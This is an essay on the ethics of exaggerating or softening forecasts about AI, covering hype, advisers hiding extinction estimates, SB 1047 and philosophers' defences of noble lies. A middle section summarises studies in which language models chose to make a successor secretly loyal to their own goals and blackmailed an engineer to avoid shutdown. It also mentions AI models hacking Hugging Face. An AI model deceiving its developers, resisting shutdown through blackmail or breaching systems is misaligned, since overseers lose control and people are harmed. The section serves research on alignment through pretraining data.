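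Machine translation is a clearer case. After a demonstration in 1954, researchers said they might solve the problem within three to five years. In 1966 a government committee reported that machines were slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and American funding almost disappeared. Unlike Lighthill, the committee compared a specific promise with human translation, a service the government was already buying.

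### "Machines of Loving Grace"

Amodei has a motive to exaggerate AI's benefits because he heads Anthropic, but his essay opens with four reasons why he and the company had said little about them. He argues that market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, while people can still do a great deal about the risks. He also worries that AI companies sound like propagandists when they praise AI, that their leaders can sound like prophets leading people to salvation, and that talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes the subject seem unreal.

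Market forces are a good argument against exaggerating AI's promise. If investors already have strong reasons to fund AI, inflating its benefits will do little good and may persuade them to spend less on safety.

Amodei described the benefits all the same, because he thinks fear alone isn't enough to motivate people and they also need a future worth working towards. He wrote that AI "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" in most fields could arrive as early as 2026, or much later, and described what might follow within five to ten years if everything went right. In biology, he expected AI to speed up the most important discoveries at least tenfold, which would mean ten or more a year instead of, by his estimate, about one.

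Amodei's essay is mostly a conditional forecast, and he says he means it sincerely, so nothing in it shows that he was exaggerating. But people may forget the condition, "if everything goes right," and remember only the cures. In January 2026 he published a 38-page sequel about the dangers. Axios reported that he thought governments, companies and the public were badly underestimating them. The two essays together are more balanced than either alone, although a salesperson could still send an investor only the first.

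### What people have done with promises about AI

Companies have continued to make large promises. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that OpenAI and others turned AGI into a marketing term, and Grba describes an industry that habitually overpromises. Neither source shows that the people making the promises did not believe them.

Some hopeful forecasts have also come close to the truth. In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By January 2026, Axios reported that AI did 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) later said that AI had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May, so the two numbers may measure different things. Amodei also seemed to mean programming everywhere, not just at a company with the best access to its own models.

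Investors are better protected against lies about the present than against lies about the future. In 2025 American prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. He had raised more than $40 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases, but prosecutors alleged that workers in the Philippines completed them by hand. If he had instead promised that AI would do the work by 2030, prosecutors would have had to prove that he didn't believe it. Sarma and colleagues say that models of AI progress increasingly shape investment, and recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

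People may avoid training for jobs they expect AI to take over. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still need radiologists, and many report shortages. In a survey of 322 Canadian medical students published in 2019, about one in six of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said anxiety about AI kept them from considering it. The survey can't show how much of that anxiety came from Hinton, and his mistake seems sincere. But a forecaster who exaggerated AI's medical skill to attract investors could discourage students in the same way, and leave patients waiting longer for scans.

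The effect on governments is harder to establish. A contributor to *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, an online discussion, claims that "Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, helped bring about Stargate. Stargate is a plan for up to $500 billion of data centres that President Trump announced with OpenAI and its partners in January 2025. But journalists had reported on an earlier version of it in March 2024, about two months before the essay appeared. The essay therefore didn't give OpenAI the idea, though it may have made politicians more receptive to it.

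In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) found that talk of future systems had helped AI companies avoid promises about the products they were already selling, since the commitments they negotiated with the White House in 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then available. He also doubted that AI would keep improving as quickly as it had, but that doubt looks too pessimistic given the progress since then.

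### AI systems as an audience

Language models also learn from forecasts about AI. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. That text includes stories and warnings about AI systems that deceive people. If a model learns from them that AI systems behave badly, it may behave badly itself when someone tells it it is an AI.

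*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by building four models that differed mainly in the text about AI they were trained on. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour), which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. One model was trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text with about 1% artificial documents added. These documents described AI systems making harmful choices in one model's training text and good choices in the other's.

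The researchers then gave the models 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one situation, inspired by *AI 2027*, an AI system designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the system's own goals. The artificial documents described situations like those in the first group of questions but not those in the second, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before any safety training.

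| What the model read about AI | Questions similar to the documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about harmful AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and the effect extended to situations the documents hadn't covered. It also lasted through post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to be helpful and safe. After this stage, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time in the first group of questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one, possibly because early exposure made the bad behaviour easier to train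 away.

These models only answered multiple-choice questions, so a model that picks the right answer might still misbehave when acting on its own in a long task. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each main kind because of the cost, and their safety training was simpler than a leading company's and aimed mostly at other dangers. The models trained on good examples also scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average in tests of general ability.

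The results give forecasters little reason to keep quiet about danger. Matching the extra 1% would take roughly 40,000 long books about harmful AI, at about 130,000 tokens each, and that much text raised the rate of harmful choices by only 6 points on one group of questions and not at all on the other. Removing most discussion of AI helped more, but that discussion included encouraging and neutral text as well as warnings.

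Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found a similar benefit in a larger model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they tested whether a model would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on stories about admirable AI systems, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants its model Claude to follow, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Training on conversations in which Claude gave people careful ethical advice was also very effective, although none showed an AI system facing such a choice itself.

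Kutasov and colleagues think the model probably learned its bad behaviour from science fiction, but showing that good stories help doesn't prove that bad stories caused the problem. Anthropic also has an interest in this explanation, because it puts some of the blame on other people's writing.

The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that any one scenario is a tiny part of the training data and that post-training usually removes the effect of such scenarios. Members of the project wrote one themselves, *AI 2027*, so they have an interest in concluding that these scenarios do little harm. They are probably right about single scenarios, but the lasting effect of good examples suggests that post-training doesn't always erase what a model learned earlier.

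### Training a model and misleading the public

Choosing hopeful text for a model needn't deceive anyone. Kutasov and colleagues gave a model clearly fictional stories about good AI systems to teach it how to behave, and nobody had to use the stories to estimate a risk. Similarly, parents who read their children stories about honest people aren't claiming that most people are honest. A forecast is different because a minister who hears "30%" takes it as the forecaster's belief and uses it to make decisions.

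A commenter in *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* argues that overly optimistic text about AI becomes "honest" if it works, because the model trained on it comes to match the description. This applies only to claims about that model, so a document saying that all AI systems are safe would still be false if other companies' systems were dangerous.

The practice could still lead to biased forecasts. Some of the artificial documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment imitated news articles and research papers. Suppose a model learned from such documents that an AI catastrophe was very unlikely, and told a minister the chance was 1% when the evidence supported 10%. The company would have misled the minister through its model, whatever it had meant the model to learn. Tice and colleagues measured how their models would act but not what they would predict, so the experiment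 can't show whether this happens. A developer could check by asking a model for the same forecasts before and after it is trained on such documents.

Putting hopeful text on the public internet is riskier, because people read it too. Silverbook's *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice* describes a project that has produced 5,000 novels about a friendly AI. Novels don't mislead readers who know they are fiction, but invented news reports about friendly AI would mislead people. Silverbook has since become more pessimistic about the method. *Special Persona Training*, a progress report on the project, warns that it may confuse models to mislead them about whether they are "benevolent angel beings".

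Developers can add good examples privately, so nobody else has to change what they publish. The examples don't have to hide the danger either. In many of the documents that worked best for Tice and colleagues, an AI system considered a harmful action, explained why it was wrong, and chose not to take it.

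## Is softening a forecast to keep influence also bias?

Some people who believe AI could kill everyone tell officials only about its smaller dangers, because they expect officials to stop listening to anyone who sounds extreme. They soften their forecasts deliberately to keep their influence, whereas climate scientists have sometimes understated dangers out of professional caution.

Suppose an adviser believes there is a 20% chance that AI will escape human control and kill everyone within ten years, and a 1% chance that terrorists will use it to start a deadly pandemic. She tells an official only about the pandemic and asks him to make companies check orders for synthetic DNA. Everything she says is true, but he leaves thinking that AI's worst danger has a 1% chance. He later votes against a law that would let the government shut down a runaway AI system. The law was worth passing if the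 chance of a runaway AI killing everyone was above 5%, so he would have supported it if she had told him her 20% estimate.

### The charge of lying

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023), who ran the AI company Conjecture, accused many people in the AI safety community of this kind of concealment. According to Leahy and Alfour, these people privately believed that all work towards AGI should already have stopped, and that there was "more than a 10% chance we all die" if it didn't. But they thought a halt was politically impossible and feared that officials would take them less seriously if they called for one, so they kept quiet about it and argued for milder measures.

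Officials who hear experts praise the milder measures may conclude that the experts think AI companies can safely carry on. Leahy and Alfour say this happened when they called for a halt and people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed. They argue that hiding a belief is lying if doing so predictably leads people to believe something false, whatever the speaker intends.

Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which an AI company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and to stop if its safeguards aren't good enough. The research group ARC called its version a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. According to Leahy and Alfour, Amodei used such a policy to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position, and experts who privately wanted a moratorium but publicly praised these policies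 made it harder for others to ask for one.

Silence like this can last even if everyone would prefer to speak. Suppose ten advisers all want a halt, but each will say so only if at least three others do. Nobody speaks, so an official who consults all ten hears no support for a halt. If any four spoke up together, the other six would follow. Leahy and Alfour want the leaders and funders of AI organisations to speak first, because other people copy them.

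They admit that honest people may lose influence at first. They still think people should be honest, even when honesty seems to increase the danger, because deception has more unintended effects than people expect. For example, it undermines possible allies and makes deception more acceptable among colleagues.

### Omission and second-best policies

The most popular reply to the post objected to the word "lying". People don't usually call keeping a belief to oneself a lie, although they may call it misleading, and an omission isn't obviously as bad as a false statement. Leahy and Alfour's definition is also too broad. A plumber who never mentions his religion will predictably leave some customers with false beliefs about it, but they aren't relying on him for that information.

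The same commenter argued that people can honestly campaign for a policy they consider second best. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and she is dishonest only if she hides her preference for $20. Likewise, an expert can think that an ideal society would halt AI and still recommend that our actual society adopt scaling policies.

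This justifies an adviser in asking for less than she wants, but not in hiding how much danger she sees. An official who knows that she puts the risk at 20% can decide for himself whether her limited proposal is enough.

Leahy and Alfour may also have been wrong about what some experts believed. Other commenters said many of those accused thought strict scaling policies could bring the risk below 10%. Paul Christiano, a researcher accused in the post of the "loudest silence", replied that he had never hidden his views and had often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk. Leahy and Alfour described private conversations but didn't identify anyone whose private statements contradicted their public ones.

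### Does plain speech work better?

Nate Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argues that softening a warning also makes it less effective. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks listeners can tell when a speaker is ashamed of a belief and then treat the belief as shameful. If he is right, an adviser who mentions extinction apologetically and gets a cold response still doesn't know how officials would respond to a confident warning.

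Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing they said was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting in as little as three years. The guests had misjudged this official, but an official who accepts a dinner invitation from people worried about AI may be unusually receptive. Soares acknowledges that people sometimes tell him such officials are probably only saying what they think their supporters want to hear.

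His other evidence is the advance praise he and Yudkowsky received for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said he had no time. People they had only a slight connection to, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, also mostly responded well.

Soares is open about how this sample was filtered. Few of the celebrities he and Yudkowsky emailed without an introduction replied, and most people who work in AI declined to comment. He can't give a full success rate because they lost track of whom they had asked. Most elected officials declined too, including some who praised the book privately and were apparently softening their own public views. Their refusals matter most because officials are the people whom advisers fear losing. The endorsements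 show that some respected people will put their names to a blunt warning, but they don't show that an adviser who gives one will keep her influence in government.

### The dispute over SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Soares had advised the bill's drafters to say explicitly that AI could cause human extinction and to propose stronger rules. One of the drafters, a friend of his, thinks the veto proved Soares wrong, because the bill was already slightly too controversial and a weaker one might have become law.

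Soares thinks the bill said too little. He quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who warned that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would protect established companies from new competitors. Soares takes these comments as evidence that politicians thought AI was an ordinary industry. He adds that people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual safety reports, so the bill seemed "fishy".

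But the bill would have required more than reports. As The Nation (2024) described it that August, developers would have had to give "reasonable assurance" that their models wouldn't cause a catastrophe, such as $500 million in damage, and be able to shut the models down in an emergency. Legislators then weakened the first requirement to "reasonable care".

Some critics thought even this bill was too alarmist. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* quotes the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley, who said it seemed "like science fiction" and wanted a narrower bill about near-term harms. In 2025 Newsom signed a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom's signing of the milder bill supports the friend's view, although by then AI had advanced and he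 had received a report from experts he had appointed.

The bill's wording may not have mattered much. Alexander (2024), in *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story*, reports that the bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. Newsom said he vetoed it because it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. Alexander doesn't believe him, and suspects he was influenced by wealthy investors such as Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election. But Alexander's account comes from anonymous supporters of the bill, who may prefer to blame donors rather than their own strategy.

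Soares concedes that he and his friend each saw the bill's failure as support for what they already believed, so it can't settle their disagreement. The friend was later surprised by how strong the book's endorsements were, but pointed out that a blunt message that worked in 2025 might have failed in 2023.

### The case for restraint

habryka and OliviaJ, in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, discussed Leahy and Alfour's post soon after it appeared. OliviaJ had worked at Conjecture and used to make the same complaint, but became more sympathetic to restraint after she moved to Washington. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, was more critical of it.

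OliviaJ had heard second-hand of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after they mentioned extinction. Other staff had told her, without giving examples, that the subject would be poorly received. She says this didn't change her mind much, because she already expected most people to find the idea strange.

Her more practical reason for restraint is that meetings are short. Explaining how AI might escape human control takes a long time, and explaining why that supports a particular policy takes even longer. So she is often tempted to mention extinction briefly and spend the rest of the meeting on how terrorists or foreign governments could misuse AI, which also worries her.

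Policy workers also fear that clumsy warnings will make officials less receptive to later ones. If a newcomer tells a congressional aide that AI will kill everyone and that companies should need a licence to build it, the aide may dismiss licensing as an idea for cranks and be harder to persuade when an experienced adviser proposes it later.

Habryka replies that for about five years policy workers used such fears to discourage others from speaking publicly. He thinks governments began to act only after people ignored this advice in 2023 and published open letters about the danger. He admits that the release of ChatGPT may have made the difference. OliviaJ doubts that people could have spoken so bluntly before the release without the backlash they feared.

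OliviaJ thinks restraint can do harm, though. An adviser who says AI has "immense potential, but also immense risks" doesn't sound like someone who thinks everyone might die, so officials may not consider drastic measures. She dislikes it when people who believe catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely say there is "some chance of catastrophe", or when people tell others to keep quiet to avoid embarrassment. She is more willing to accept silence if a warning might lead governments to speed up AI. Overall, she suspects policy workers overestimate the downsides of honesty.

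Some advisers also hide their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has funded much work on AI risk. Habryka worries most that if officials discovered that a network of advisers had concealed its connections and beliefs, they might distrust everyone in it, including people who had been open.

Even people who criticise restraint can be tempted by it. Habryka says Alfour had earlier pressed LessWrong to delete comments criticising OpenAI because they would damage relations with the company. OliviaJ had heard a somewhat different account from Conjecture.

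### How Congress responded in 2026

In September 2026 members of Congress heard unusually blunt warnings. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a researcher still at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%, according to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*.

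*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress responded by calling for urgent action. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Cruz called the situation "scary stuff" and hoped to make progress on a bill Senator Amy Klobuchar was writing about catastrophic risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

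Others reacted as advocates of restraint would expect. A senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility, but still supported a special committee on AI. Cruz and Sacks questioned whether Coxon was working with campaign groups, although Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that emergency regulation would make the country "lose the race to China". The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported in mid-September that no House bill seemed close to becoming law.

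Johnson's answer is evidence against part of Soares's explanation for the failure of SB 1047. Soares thought politicians brought up China because nobody had told them plainly about extinction, but Johnson brought up China after researchers had told the whole country about the risk. Cruz's response supports Soares's explanation better, though Cruz may have been reacting to OpenAI's models hacking Hugging Face as much as to anything Coxon said.

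Congress had also heard blunt warnings before. ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, had briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March, according to Andrea Miotti (2026) in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*. Miotti also reports that over 110 British lawmakers have joined the group in recognising superintelligence as a national security threat. These figures come from a group already committed to blunt warnings, whose American director is now Leahy. The briefings may have prepared Congress for Coxon's message, but the rush of proposals came only after the hack and his resignation.

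Blunt warnings and moderate proposals can also help each other. Senators were already working on Klobuchar's bill in July, before Coxon resigned, so when his warning alarmed their colleagues, they could offer something more modest than a ban.

### Emphasis and false estimates

An adviser can't tell an official everything she believes, so she has to choose what to say first. OliviaJ suggests she should speak clearly enough to bring his expectations as close to reality as she reasonably can. Whether she has biased her forecast depends on what he concludes about the danger and whether he is relying on her to tell him about it.

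Choosing what to emphasise need not mislead the listener. Suppose the adviser who puts the risk of extinction at 20% has ten minutes with an official in charge of hospital computers. She talks about cyberattacks, because he can do something about those. He doesn't take this as her view of AI's dangers in general, and if he asks whether anything worries her more, she tells him about the 20%.

Now suppose an official who is writing a national plan for AI asks her to describe the worst dangers. She describes only the pandemic. He writes that the worst danger has a 1% chance of happening, and she approves the draft. She has shaded her forecast, just as if she had told him there was a 1% chance of extinction. If she didn't want to discuss extinction, she could have told him that her answer left out a danger she considered much greater.

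An expert who claims not to know is harder to judge. At a 2023 Senate hearing, a senator asked Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, how great a risk AGI posed and how soon it might matter. Matheny said "I don't know", called it a difficult question, and recommended audits and other safeguards. Habryka considers this answer evasive, but Matheny may simply have been very uncertain. If he had a rough estimate, he could have given it and said how little he trusted it.

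## Can misleading people about a grave danger be morally right?

Most people accept that some lies are right. If a murderer asks where his intended victim is hiding, few would blame someone for sending him the wrong way. A forecaster who thinks AI might kill everyone could reason that if it is permissible to lie to save one person, it is also permissible to tell a minister the risk is 30% when she believes it is 10%, in order to save humanity.

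But unlike a murderer, the minister has done nothing to lose his claim to the truth, and she needs him to keep believing her. Anyone who defends misleading him has to explain why she is entitled to do so.

### Jonas and the prophecy of doom

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that technology had given people the power to destroy humanity but not the foresight to know whether they were doing so. He thought fear could help, because people often discover what they value only when they imagine losing it. He concluded that they have a duty to picture the distant effects of technology and let themselves be afraid. He called this the "heuristics of fear".

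Jonas also proposed that when the stakes are this high, people should give more weight to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss. He argued that a large undertaking can go wrong in many ways and right in only a few, that people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil, and that nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence.

Jonas's rule for making decisions is to treat a possible catastrophe as if it were certain, which is much stricter than weighing the drawbacks of precautions against the losses they might prevent. A minister who followed the rule would act on an honest forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophe, so the forecaster would have no need to say 30%.

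Another of Jonas's sentences sounds more like permission to exaggerate, though he didn't say that warnings had to be false. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes it as "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". Jonas went on to say that it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists later because things had turned out well. *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (Dupuy, 2020) quotes a further clause, in which Jonas adds that the alarmists' blunder may be their merit. He was defending people whose warnings had worked, and even someone who sincerely says "this will happen unless we act" hopes to be proved wrong.

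He considered deception elsewhere in the book. He doubted that people would willingly accept the sacrifices he thought necessary, and wondered whether leaders might have to win them over with a hopeful ideology while acting out of fear themselves. This deception would have exaggerated promise rather than danger. He called it a dangerous game and stopped short of recommending it.

### Dupuy's enlightened doomsaying

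Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher influenced by Jonas, comes closer to recommending a false forecast. He set out his view in a 2002 book, published in English as *How to Think About Catastrophe* (2022). He thinks people often know about a danger without believing in it. In his lecture *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he recalls the writer Primo Levi asking why many European Jews refused to believe in the extermination even on the railway platform at Auschwitz.

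If Dupuy is right, giving people more evidence may not be enough, because as long as they see a catastrophe as one of several possible futures, they will assume they are heading for a different one. His remedy, "enlightened doomsaying", is to speak of the catastrophe as part of a future that is already fixed. The aim is to make predictions "so that they will not come true", a phrase *Making Catastrophe ‘Possible’* quotes from the book.

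Trying to prevent a fixed future seems contradictory. Patheos' *The Jonah Paradox* quotes Dupuy naming this problem after both Hans Jonas and the biblical prophet Jonah, who was supposed to announce that Nineveh would fall. On Dupuy's reading, Jonah ran away because he foresaw that the people would repent, God would spare them, and he would look like a false prophet.

Dupuy answers that the catastrophe remains in the future. He argues that nuclear war has not happened partly because people have kept seeing it as their fate, and that an accident could still cause it. The prophet should therefore announce a disaster that people can keep postponing but can't rule out.

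Whether this is shading depends on what listeners take the prophet to mean. She misreports a probability if she believes the chance of doom is 40% and a minister takes "we are doomed" as a forecast of 100%, but not if listeners understand it as an invitation to imagine the future vividly. In the earlier example of a self-defeating warning, publishing a forecast of 100% would bring the true chance down to zero, or slightly above zero allowing for an unlikely accident, so she would know that her forecast was false.

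### Noble lies and secret exceptions

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates suggests that the rulers of an ideal city should tell its citizens a "noble lie" to keep the city united. According to the lie, all the citizens were born from the land they live on, so they are brothers and must defend it. A god also mixed gold, silver, or iron and bronze into each person's soul, which determined whether that person should rule, fight or work.

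Plato's defence of lying is of little use to most forecasters because he reserved lying for rulers, just as medicine should be reserved for doctors. He thought a private citizen who lied to the rulers did something worse than a patient who lied to his doctor. A forecaster who exaggerates to a minister is in the citizen's position, and may lead the minister to choose the wrong policy.

Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century English utilitarian, argued more generally that some acts may be right only if they stay secret. Utilitarians judge acts by how much good they do, and an act can do more good in secret than in the open. A single biased forecast might save lives if nobody ever discovered the bias, but a public rule allowing such forecasts would lead people to disbelieve all forecasters. Sidgwick thought it would be harmful for many people to hold his view, so he added that the view itself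 should stay fairly secret.

The philosopher Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences from which British governors ran the colonies. In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick, arguing that anyone who judges acts by their consequences must accept that it is sometimes right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly. That seems correct, but the argument doesn't show that such cases are common. In a reply, *Publicity in morality*, Brad Hooker points out that de Lazari-Radek and Singer themselves accept strong reasons for openness in most circumstances.

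Defending secrecy in public can also make people doubt what its defenders say about other subjects. Peter Singer once argued that people in rich countries should give away most of what they don't need, but later recommended a target of roughly 10% of income. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan suspects that Singer still holds the stricter view and hides it because it puts people off, and cites the paper on secrecy as support. Singer can defend the lower target openly, since people may give more in total if he asks each for less. But his readers can no longer rule out Caplan's explanation, because Singer has told them that such concealment can be right. A forecaster who publicly defended shading forecasts would face the same suspicion about every number she gave.

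### Bok's publicity test

Sissela Bok, in *Lying: Moral Choice in Public and Private Life* (1978), proposed that a lie is justified only if the liar could defend it to a public of reasonable people, including the people the lie is meant to deceive. Consulting one's conscience isn't enough, because liars tend to overrate their motives and underrate both the chance of discovery and the damage to trust. Asking friends may not help either if they share the liar's outlook. Before any of this, anyone considering a lie should look for a truthful way to get the same result.

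The test permits some deception. Bok allowed deceptive practices that people could debate and agree to in advance, such as unmarked police cars. Drivers know the police use them, but the cars still work because nobody can tell which ones they are.

A deliberately biased forecast is different. If a legislature publicly authorised an agency to triple all its estimates of AI risk, ministers would divide them by three. The agency would deceive only people who hadn't heard about the policy, and it would be hard to argue that they had agreed to it.

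Sidgwick could reply that the test begs the question, since his point was that some acts are right only if they are kept secret. But secrecy also removes a check on the forecaster's reasoning. She may have overlooked a cheaper precaution or misjudged how the minister will react, and she can't consult the people best able to tell her so.

### Consent

In a democracy, people are supposed to agree to the policies they live under, at least through their representatives. Suppose a city holds a referendum on whether each household should pay $100 for protection against AI-assisted cyberattacks. One voter thinks this is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 20%. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% announces 30%, and the voter says yes. She has not really consented, because she agreed to pay for protection against an attack three times as likely as the forecaster believed. An adviser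 who leaves out the danger he considers greatest also takes away people's choice.

The forecaster might answer that the voter would have agreed if she had understood the situation properly. But if the voter would have said yes to an honest 10%, the lie was unnecessary, and if she would have considered 10% carefully and said no, the forecaster has overruled her. The forecaster can claim to serve voters' own aims only when they would dismiss 10% out of muddled thinking but say yes if they thought it through. Even then, the forecaster has to be able to recognise muddled thinking, and people who feel strongly about a danger easily mistake disagreement for confusion.

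Consent matters less when the listener is endangering other people. If a government may force an AI company to take a precaution that protects the public, then tricking the company into taking it doesn't deprive the company of a right to refuse. But the deception does bypass the legislature and the courts, which could have considered whether the precaution was worth its cost.

### Stephen John's case against openness

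In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), the philosopher Stephen John uses the example of climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent.

John begins with how people learn from experts whose evidence they can't check. He says they rely on two premises, which *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* (Barimah, 2024) quotes. The sociological premise is that scientific institutions work well enough that the best explanation for why a scientist makes a claim is that it meets scientific standards of evidence. The epistemological premise is that if a claim meets those standards, people should accept it too. Many people who reject climate science accept the second premise but deny the first, because they think politics or money explains what climate scientists say.

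Neither premise is about what the individual scientist believes. A spokesperson can properly report a panel's conclusion even if she disagrees with it. Conversely, in *Scientific deceit* (2018), John imagines a climate scientist who believes, based on evidence that other scientists haven't reviewed, that warming will be worse than feared. If her field's standards require review, she would be wrong to make that claim in her role as a scientist.

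John thinks openness can be harmful because many people have an unrealistic picture of science. They expect certainty, and take ordinary doubts and disagreements as signs of incompetence or fraud. In 2009, shortly before an international climate summit, emails between climate scientists became public. One mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". The emails convinced many people that there had been fraud, though several investigations found none.

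John therefore holds that experts may sometimes hide their doubts or give falsely precise figures if this leads people to beliefs that the evidence supports. He calls this "well-leading", the benevolent counterpart of misleading. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, discusses John's example of a shepherd who sees one wolf but shouts that there is a pack. The villagers are wrong about the number of wolves but right that the sheep are in danger, and they come to help. *Science Communication Paternalism and Spillovers* similarly interprets John as allowing scientists to withhold some findings and make somewhat misleading statements if more people would then accept the main conclusions of climate science. Stephen Schneider described the same temptation in 1989.

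John does, however, object to "wishful speaking", which means making a claim without enough evidence to establish it because of the practical benefits of having people believe it. He imagines an epidemiologist who says that a vaccine is safe, although her evidence falls short, because she wants parents to keep vaccinating their children. He considers this deceitful even if it has good consequences, though he doesn't claim that such deceit is always wrong, all things considered.

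The forecaster who tells the minister 30% resembles the epidemiologist more closely than the shepherd. She might compare herself to the shepherd because the minister would come to believe, correctly, that AI is dangerous. But no scientific institution has established that the risk is 30%, and she gives that figure because she wants him to act. Even 10% is one person's judgement in a field where experts' estimates differ widely. John's argument would apply better to a panel that had firmly established a range of 9% to 11% and told the public "10%" to avoid confusion.

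### Replies to John

Figdor doubts that even the shepherd is innocent. He wants the villagers to save the sheep, so he too uses their beliefs as a means to a practical end. If wishful speaking is wrong because it treats people this way, she argues, his lie is wrong too. The whole village may also come when two people would have been enough, leaving their own homes unguarded.

She adds that John's two premises leave out people's choice of which source to put first among the scientific bodies, companies, churches and news outlets they hear from. When scientists can't assume that the public will defer to them, openness is one way to earn its respect. People who forecast AGI also have to compete for the public's attention, and none of them has the standing that climate science once had.

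Barimah sees trust in experts as a moral relationship. An expert who advises the public invites people to depend on her, so if she misleads them, they feel betrayed and not merely let down, as they would be by a faulty thermometer. Kelsall's *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities* also rejects John's position.

Barimah draws the opposite lesson from the 2009 emails. He argues that the scientists hadn't been open to begin with, and that if they had explained earlier how they weighed their evidence, their critics would have had less to expose. This is plausible but doesn't fully answer John, because people who expect certainty might have misread the explanations too.

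Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, suggests a way round that problem. Most people judge experts with the help of representatives, journalists or campaign groups who have time to look closely, as many people with AIDS relied on ACT UP activists to scrutinise medical trials. An expert can be open with these intermediaries, who can tell an ordinary disagreement from fraud.

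Moore mainly objects that well-leading can't work if the experts admit to it, and that it works only on people who already trust them. John's example began with people who distrusted climate scientists, and discovering that the scientists had concealed something gave these people another reason to distrust them. People such as Moreno and Huang similarly distrust forecasts of AI catastrophe.

Moore is reminded of a 1961 survey in which about 90% of American doctors said they would usually not tell a patient about a diagnosis of cancer. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves. When researchers put the same questions to doctors at another hospital in the late 1970s, 97% preferred to tell patients. The earlier doctors meant well, but their silence had kept them from finding out how well patients could cope with the truth.

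### The chance of exposure

Even someone who judges acts only by their consequences has to consider what happens if people find out. Suppose a shaded forecast gains 1 if it works and costs 10 if people discover it, because they stop listening to her and to others like her. If the chance of exposure is p, and the forecast works whenever nobody discovers it, she should expect a net gain of

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 10 = 1 − 11p.

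This is positive only if p is below 1/11, or about 9%. The same sum applies to someone exaggerating AI's promise.

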